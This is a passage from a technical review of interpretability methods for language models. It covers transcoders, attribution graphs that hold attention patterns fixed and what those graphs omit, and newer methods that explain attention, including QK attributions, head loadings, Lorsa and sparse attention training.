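These results fit the common account better than the deactivation neurons do. A head could simply bring the first "as" forward from "as early", and the neuron could combine it with the current word. But if the head recognises the phrase, the neuron only turns the result into a prediction. We can't distinguish these cases using the dot product, because it measures what reaches the neuron, not which layer computed it.

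### MLPs that move information

An MLP can move information if it takes its inputs from several positions, which the MLPs in a standard transformer never do. MLP-Mixer, a 2021 network for classifying images, works this way. It cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each, which gives a table with one row per patch. One kind of MLP processes each row separately, as in a transformer. Another processes each column, so it reads the same slot at every position and writes to that slot at every position:

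$$c \;\to\; c + W_2\, f(W_1\, c)$$

Here $c$ is one column of the table, and the network uses the same two matrices for every column. (The formula leaves out normalisation.)

For "hot dog", the *hot* column is (1, 0). A column MLP could add 0.75 to its second entry, moving information about "hot" to the position of "dog" without attention. But the matrices link position 1 to position 2 rather than "hot" to "dog". In "a hot dog", the two words are at positions 2 and 3, so linking them requires different matrix entries. The activation function lets the content influence how much passes through, because a neuron can output zero when its input is negative. But the network never compares two positions to determine which to connect.

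Attention therefore adds a way to choose a source by its content, wherever it is in the text. This matches the training experiments, in which MixiT's fixed mixing was enough for addition but failed at retrieving a value from a list. Selection by content also explains why neurons can steer attention in a transformer. In MLP-Mixer, the MLPs that process single patches can change what the column MLPs read, but without queries or keys they can't redirect where the column MLPs read from.

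## Replacement models that hold attention patterns fixed

Since 2025, researchers have explained many model behaviours with attribution graphs, which break an output down into the effects of individual features on each other. The method replaces the MLPs with more readable components but holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graphs omit any effect an MLP has on where a later head attends.

### Transcoders

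To trace a circuit, researchers need units smaller than a whole layer. MLP neurons seemed unsuitable because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share neurons.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders in 2024 as a way around this. A transcoder is itself a small network with one hidden layer. It usually has many more hidden units than the MLP it imitates, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

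$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat y = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature, which ideally responds to a single concept (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). A sparse autoencoder also produces features, but it reconstructs its own input vector, so it only describes what that vector contains. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

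### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a version that covers all of a model's MLPs at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the predicted MLP outputs are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

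JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|w_i^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

The left-hand sum measures how far the predictions are from the real MLP outputs $y^\ell$. The right-hand sum penalises active features, and $w_i^\ell$ in it collects everything that feature $i$ writes. Since tanh levels off at 1, strengthening an active feature soon adds little to the penalty, while activating another one adds more. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. The objective has no term for attention, and the attention layers keep their original weights.

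The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it fails to capture a substantial part of the MLPs' output.

Circuits are shorter when features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer.

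### A replacement model for one prompt

A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder substituted for all its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models of an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the cases. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

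A local replacement model is built to explain a particular prompt more accurately. It adds a constant at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run.

The local replacement model's output then matches the original model's exactly on that prompt. The constants make up any difference, so the outputs would match no matter how poor the transcoder was. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

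An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model gets its answer. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the likely next tokens and the added constants, which are called error nodes. An error node affects other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where its value comes from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

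### Why every edge is linear

A transformer is nonlinear in three places: the MLP activation functions, the attention patterns and the normalisation. Transcoder features replace the MLP activation functions, and freezing makes the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant. Only additions and multiplications by fixed matrices then remain between one feature and the next, so the input to a feature, before its threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

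The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_p e_t^\top M_p\, d_s$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s$ is the vector it writes at the layer where the path starts, and $e_t$ is the direction that the target reads. The sum covers every path $p$ from one to the other that does not pass through another feature. Setting normalisation aside, a step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through an attention head from position $j$ to position $i$ multiplies it by

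$$A_{ij}\, W_O W_V$$

The matrix $M_p$ is the product of these steps. The matrices and the vectors $d_s$ and $e_t$ are the same for every prompt, so only $a_s$ and the attention weight $A_{ij}$ vary. The edges into $s$ explain $a_s$, but nothing in the graph explains $A_{ij}$, which the method holds constant.

In the "hot dog" model, the edge from "hot" through the head is $1 \times 0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$. It leaves out the 0.41 per unit that a small change in the *hot* slot adds through the key.

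The graph leaves out only how a head determines where to attend. It still includes how the head transforms the content it reads, because the OV matrix is part of the edge. For example, a successor head could appear as an edge from a "Monday" feature to a "Tuesday" feature.

### When the answer depends on where a head looks

Suppose a text lists "Paris" and "Tokyo" and ends with a request for either the first or the second city. A head at the last token can attend to the two names, and its OV circuit copies the name the head attends to. If the last token is "first", the attention score is 2 for "Paris" and −2 for "Tokyo". If it is "second", the scores are reversed.

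With "first" in the prompt, the softmax gives "Paris" a weight of $e^2/(e^2 + e^{-2}) = 0.98$ and "Tokyo" a weight of 0.02. The head writes in favour of each city by these amounts, and the model answers "Paris". The frozen graph has an edge of 0.98 from "Paris" to the answer, an edge of 0.02 from "Tokyo", and no edge from "first".

If "second" replaces "first", the real head attends to "Tokyo" instead, and the answer changes to "Tokyo". The local replacement model still uses the old attention weights, so it would output "Paris" again. Its graph attributes the answer entirely to the content that the head fetched, and not to the word that determined which content to fetch.

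Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature that is active just after the letter B in the list, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Investigating further, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark a correct answer, and interventions showed that these matter. They suspect that the features attract attention to the right option, but they did not work out the whole mechanism.

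The usual check on a graph does not reveal such omissions. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model and measuring the effect on later features and the output. They keep the attention patterns fixed during these tests too. In the example with two cities, suppressing "first" would leave the answer unchanged, which would seem to confirm the graph.

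### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. Both use each edge's share of the input to its node, which is the edge's absolute value divided by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into that node. The influence of a path is the product of its edges' shares. Every path traced back from the answer ends at either a token embedding or an error node.

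The replacement score is the share of this influence that comes from embeddings and so has passed only through features. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that influence the answer more.

Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. Suppose also that the feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is then $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score is higher because it also counts partly explained steps.

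*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the latest published values, for cross-layer transcoders trained on Qwen3-8B-Base. Each token used exactly 360 features, spread over the layers as needed. On 100 prompts, the replacement score averaged 0.617 and the completeness score 0.902. A transcoder with JumpReLU, the activation function that Ameisen and colleagues used, scored 0.589 and 0.897 with more active features. A sample graph that Ameisen and colleagues published for their 18-layer model scored 0.61 and 0.80, but a single graph from another model is not a fair comparison.

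Features account for about 90% of the input at a typical step but only about 60% of the influence from prompt to answer, because the unexplained parts accumulate across steps. If features explained 90% of each step, they would explain about 59% of a five-step path.

Neither score covers attention patterns. The graph for the two cities would score 1.0 on both because it has no error nodes, even though it omits the word that determines the answer.

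The choice of prompts makes this harder to notice. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts where the correct next token had not appeared earlier in the text. This rules out easy repetition, but it also excludes cases like "Aunt Sally", where the model has to use attention to retrieve the answer from earlier in the text. They also discarded tokens with extreme activations during both training and evaluation. Almost all of these were first tokens, which are the usual attention sinks.

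### The case for freezing attention

Freezing attention patterns was a reasonable way to make progress. MLPs stay nonlinear even when the patterns are fixed, and early circuit studies had mostly left MLPs out, so transcoders addressed the part of the model that researchers understood least. Ameisen and colleagues describe freezing as a standard way to split the problem into first explaining what the model does given its attention patterns and then explaining the patterns.

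Linear edges also make it clear how much each feature contributes. If two features interact nonlinearly, there may be no unique way to divide their joint effect between them. In an attribution graph the contributions add up. A single backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a node, whereas ablation would require a separate run for each source.

Interventions have supported explanations drawn from the graphs. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which favours sums ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This agrees with the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in MLP neurons, and also shows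 how the heuristics feed into each other.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to study how Qwen3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to output "an" rather than "a" before "accountant". In the graph, features for "accountant" are already active at "is" and help activate features for "an". Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to output "an" where it was correct. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the graph's edges are exact only for the given attention patterns and normalisation, but they consider the approach useful in practice.

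These successes show that transcoders can make some MLP computation readable. They are weak evidence that MLPs do most of a model's computing, because Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention patterns were not central. In many other cases, they write, holding attention patterns fixed makes their graphs "essentially useless". They suggest QK attribution as a possible remedy.

They also acknowledge problems with the MLP side. Error nodes can hide almost everything. In one disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may give a certain answer because something kept a feature from activating.

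### Do transcoders compute in the same way as MLPs?

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs by a different mechanism. Researchers at Anthropic studied this risk in 2025 with a toy model of unfaithful transcoders. An invented example shows how it can arise. Suppose an MLP has one neuron for "red" and another for "square", and each writes 1 into the same slot. If everything red in the training text is square and vice versa, a transcoder can use a single "red square" feature that writes 2. It makes no errors in training, and the sparsity penalty favours it because it uses one active feature instead of two. For a red circle, however, the MLP writes 1 and the transcoder writes nothing.

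Similarly, if the original model strengthens the feature in the Copenhagen example over several layers, the cross-layer transcoder's single step describes a different process. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

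Others question whether transcoders are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". Earlier comparisons had used MLP outputs to the residual stream. Using neuron activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, which was about as few as with features from sparse autoencoders.

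Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the intermediate step, "Texas", in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing these neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

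But the ablations replaced only MLP neurons, so every attention layer kept working alongside the 200 neurons. The MLPs similarly kept working in Wang and colleagues' test of the indirect-object circuit.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. The study examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for features that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. Such features typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers, but were much less common in early layers.

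The remaining features seem less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. When the transcoders had about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. They also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The copies of neurons alone also scored about 0.3, while the other features scored about 0.05.

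Transcoders still have some advantages. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. This almost never happened for neurons. The study mainly covers single-layer transcoders, but preliminary results for two cross-layer transcoders suggest that features that write more to later layers resemble neurons less.

Switching from transcoder features to neurons would remove the reconstruction errors but would not bring back the missing information about attention, because the scoring method both groups use to trace circuits through neurons also freezes the attention patterns.

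## Methods that explain attention as well

The frozen attribution graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt has a direct edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that "Sally". Kamath and colleagues also point out that the edge adds up the effects of many attention heads, so we can't see which heads carried the name.

They fill the first gap with QK attributions and the second with what they call head loadings.

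### QK attributions

A QK attribution is the expansion of an attention score into pairs of features, applied to features from a real model. To get these features, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which let them write each vector as a sum of features, a constant bias $\beta$ and an error $\varepsilon$ for whatever the autoencoder missed. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score of position $j$ for a head at position $i$ is then

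$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(\sum_m a_m f_m + \beta + \varepsilon_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}\, \Big(\sum_n c_n g_n + \beta + \varepsilon_j\Big)$$

Besides the feature pairs, the product includes terms that involve the bias or the errors. All the terms add up exactly to the score, and sorting them by size shows which pairs mattered most. (If the model normalises its vectors first, one has to replace the normalisation with a linear approximation.)

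Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" can attend to "Sally" or to "Tom", a name from elsewhere in the text. For "Sally", the pairing of "aunt" in the query with "name of an aunt or uncle" in the key adds 3 to the attention score. The key's "first name" feature adds 0.5 when paired with "aunt" and another 0.5 when paired with the query's bias, for a total of 4. "Tom" has only the "first name" feature and scores 1, so the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.95. If we delete "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key, both names score 1 and each gets half of the attention.

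### Head loadings

A QK attribution explains one head at one pair of positions, and a large model has far too many of these to inspect. Head loadings show which ones matter for a given edge. Take a source feature at position $j$ with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature one layer later at position $i$ with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

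$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

and each term of the sum is the loading of one head. If both activations are 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.8 and an OV effect of 2 has a loading of 1.6. A second head with a weight of 0.1 and an OV effect of 4 has a loading of 0.4, so the first head carries 80% of the edge.

The formula works only if the two features are one layer apart. Features in a transcoder graph can be many layers apart, and information can then pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any of the 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives 13 options per layer. Over five layers that makes 371,293 paths, not counting the different positions a path could visit. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

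### Three ways to shorten the paths

Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to place features between the layers so that no edge passes through two attention heads in a row.

One is the multi-token transcoder, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe as a transcoder that also covers attention. An encoder reads the vector at each position $j$ and produces an activation $z_{k,j}$ for each feature $k$. Every feature has its own fixed mixture of the layer's real attention patterns, with weights $c_{k,h}$, and this mixture carries the activation to other positions. A decoder then writes the feature's direction $d_k$ there:

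$$\hat y_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h c_{k,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, z_{k,j}$$

Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, including one that attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to be as accurate as the unrestricted version. They take this as evidence of attention superposition, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads and one head takes part in several behaviours.

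Jermyn and colleagues also found that some features attended only to the current token, even when they trained the transcoder only on the attention layer's output. These features move nothing between positions, so they conclude that attention heads do some purely local computation. They also found signs that where a head attends and what it copies are linked. Elhage and colleagues had shown that the two are separable in the algebra of a head, but features that learned both jointly were easier to interpret, and usually more accurate, than ordinary autoencoder features moved by a head. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat all of these results like a talk at a lab meeting, so the evidence is tentative.

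Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer and add their features to the graph. Jermyn and colleagues found this only moderately useful, because the new features were often similar to ones already in the graph or easy to guess from them. Neither method explains why a head attends where it does, because the multi-token transcoder reuses the original model's attention patterns and the autoencoders are trained only on the attention layers' outputs.

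Kamath and colleagues chose the remaining method, training autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connecting features in neighbouring layers. With the other two methods, errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. However, the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question or be impossible to interpret. The method therefore helps explain attention but leaves the MLPs harder to interpret than they were with transcoders, which kept attention frozen.

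### Why the model attends to "Sally"

A small set of heads carries the edge from "Sally" to the prediction. According to their QK attributions, these heads combine two heuristics: they attend to any name, and in particular to the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the keys of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. The content that these heads copied therefore stayed the same. Without these features, the model no longer repeated "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

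This is much stronger evidence than a test with frozen attention patterns could give, because the change affects where the heads attend. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to change so many heads because of self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stop. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

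The explanation so far assumes that the vector at "Sally" already includes the information that this is an aunt's name. Other heads supply that information by attending from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query and features for titles, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", in the key, rather than from the previous token's position.

A variant of the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", and the model continues it with "Sue". Two matches raise the attention score of "Sue". "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of an aunt or uncle" appears in both the query and the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. If the head reduced each position to a single number and multiplied the two numbers, these cross terms would contribute as well. The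 QK circuit therefore compares at least two properties at once. Kamath and colleagues call even this a drastic simplification, because many other pairs contribute too.

### Choosing option B

In the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the frozen graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list. QK attributions show that the heads involved respond to "correct answer" features in the key. Part of this comes from the query's bias, which is the same in every text, so the heads always favor content that the model has marked as correct. They favor it more strongly when the context requires a choice between options.

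Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "correct answer" features at option B and, in further tests, also added them to option A or C. The model's answer changed, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism. The heads select the answer, but they rely on a mark that earlier layers placed on "1945".

Researchers used the same method to find the concordance heads and to gather the evidence about which heads turn "small" into "large". All of these cases come from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a handful of prompts that the researchers picked because attention seemed to matter in them. The cases show that attention scores can decide an answer, but they don't show how often this happens.

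### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

QK attributions explain the heads that a model happens to have. If attention superposition is common, one head mixes several behaviours and its scores mix several explanations. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, therefore replace each attention layer with a much larger number of simpler units. (Zhengfu He, the first author, is not the He of the layer-removal studies.)

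The method, Lorsa, does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. Each unit $h$ reads a single number from each position, using a vector $w_v^h$, and writes in a single direction $w_o^h$. Its activation at position $i$ is

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(w_v^h \cdot x_j\big)$$

and the layer's output is the sum of $z_i^h\, w_o^h$ over the units with the largest activations at that position. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and that of the original attention layer.

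In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of each layer, and 128 of them are active at each token. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original. Each group of 128 units shares one set of query and key weights, so each layer has only 256 distinct attention patterns. He and colleagues would have preferred much simpler QK circuits, but accuracy dropped when they reduced the number of dimensions. This agrees with the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, where one head compares several properties.

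About a quarter of the units correspond to behaviour that the original model spreads over several heads. In Pythia 160M, for example, one unit performs induction only for the word "you", and two heads in the same layer contribute almost equally to that behaviour. Other units match known types of head, including successor heads and heads that attend to the first token. He and colleagues also had a language model describe units from examples and scored how well the descriptions predicted the units' behaviour. In 24 comparisons with autoencoder features, the units scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15.

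The arithmetic units in Llama 3.1 8B are the most relevant to the division of labour between attention and MLP layers. For "36+62=", three units bring the first number to the last position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more units do the same for 62.

These units move the numbers without adding them, which supports the common account and agrees with what Nikankin and colleagues found in the same type of model. Each unit passes on only one rough property of a number, and the properties together identify it. This resembles the "bag of heuristics" in the MLP neurons, so the rough categories may exist before the MLPs start calculating.

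Most of Lorsa's units are never active, so much of the training effort is wasted. Lorsa also keeps only the most active units, a nonlinear step that the original layer does not have, so it could match the layer's output through a different computation, as transcoders can. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find units in different layers that work together, as the two steps of induction do. Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar replacement with many simple heads. They found some that could be interpreted, but gave priority to other methods after persistent training problems.

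### Complete Replacement Models

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer, and Lorsa replaces an attention layer. *Bridging the Attention Gap*, by the OpenMOSS research team at Fudan University, combines the two in a Complete Replacement Model, in which sparse units replace every attention and MLP layer. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* page dates the work to 12 February 2026.

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that, since April 2026, anyone can generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. One example uses the familiar question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graphs show transcoder features as circles and Lorsa units as triangles, so a step that was hidden inside an edge is now a node with its own description. The released version has about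 16,000 Lorsa units per layer.

For each Lorsa unit, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* also lists the pairs of query and key features, and the single features, that contributed most to the unit attending from one position to another. In the example with "Sally" and "Tom", the strongest pair contributes 3, while the single feature "aunt" contributes 3.5 because it also takes part in a second pair.

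This removes the main omission of the frozen graphs, at least in form. How far one can trust the resulting graphs depends on their errors, which now come from two sets of approximations. Kamath and colleagues rejected alternatives that would have let errors accumulate from layer to layer, and a Complete Replacement Model faces the same risk. Such models are also recent, and the field mostly works without them. For example, the Circuit Tracer that Barez and colleagues describe in their survey still freezes attention.

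### Training a model to attend less

Instead of looking for a simpler description of attention, one can make the attention itself simpler. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give existing models some extra training that penalises every connection between two positions. They add a gate $g_{ij}$ to each attention weight:

$$h(x)_i = W_O\sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

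The gate is either 0 or 1, and the chance that it is 1 depends on the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, provided the model still predicts text about as well as before. The penalty on open gates rises when the model does better than this target and falls when it does worse.

In GPT-2 small, 0.22% of the possible connections remained open, and the average loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo 7B, 0.44% remained open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. So at most positions, a given head in the sparse GPT-2 reads nothing, which an ordinary head cannot do.

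The circuits shrank as well. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions and measured how much of each edge in ten attribution graphs depended on each part of the attention layers. To cover 90% of an edge, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (each pair is one position attending to another within one head). This calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours.

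For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carry 80% of the effect of "large" on the prediction "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. Draye and colleagues say that their results agree with those of Kamath and colleagues, but the details differ. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "opposite" features act through the query at the current position, whereas in the sparse GPT-2 they act through the key at "large". An earlier layer of the sparse GPT-2 must therefore already have moved the information about "opposite" to that word.

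Draye and colleagues infer that much of the computation in attention is redundant. That is plausible for the connections, but they retrained all of GPT-2's weights to make the sparse model, including those of the MLPs, so the MLPs may have taken over some work that attention used to do. A clear circuit in the sparse model is therefore a hypothesis about the original model that still needs testing.

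In their smallest experiment, a four-layer model with one head per layer learned to add two-digit numbers under the same penalty. Through the surviving connections, its first layer attends to the digits it has to add, and its second layer attends to the carry only when there is one. Attention mostly moves digits in this task, but what it moves depends on whether the addition produces a carry.

### Splitting a score without trained features

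QK attributions need autoencoders, which leave errors. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) avoids them by splitting the QK matrix itself. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction $u_k$ on the query side and one direction $v_k$ on the key side. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of part $k$. A few parts often dominate, and one can follow them back to the earlier heads that wrote in those directions. The drawback is that nothing guarantees that a direction in the matrix stands for something a person would recognise.

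The study traced only heads that put at least half of their attention on one token, and followed only the parts that raised the score. Attention-causal communication is another approach to finding the signals that cause a head to attend where it does, and a 2026 method called ACC++ builds on it.

### What these methods leave unexplained

All of these methods explain attention scores better than they explain attention weights, which also depend on competition between positions in the softmax. In the example with "Sally", suppose the text also contains a word with a score of 6. "Sally" still scores 4, for the same reasons as before, but it now gets only 12% of the two words' combined weight. Jermyn and colleagues have been working on QK diagonalization, which might help. It learns pairs of query and key features, in which each query feature interacts only with its own partner, and trains them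 to reproduce the attention pattern after the softmax.

Words compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because negative terms lowered the scores of other words. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* reports that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend, although its tracing method leaves them out. QK attributions include negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues have to find the important ones by hand.

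The feature pairs in the "Aunt Sally" analysis also do not explain how "Sally" attends to the most recent title, as it should, when a text mentions several people with titles. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key by angles that depend on their positions. The same two features can therefore contribute different amounts to the attention score at different distances, and no feature in the residual stream accounts for the difference.

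Finally, the graphs still contain error nodes, sometimes at the crucial step. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" mark to features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War II" in the question. Error nodes hide how the information from the question reached "1945" and combined with the information already there. The graph therefore shows how the model finds the option marked as correct, but not whether an attention layer or an MLP determined that it was correct.
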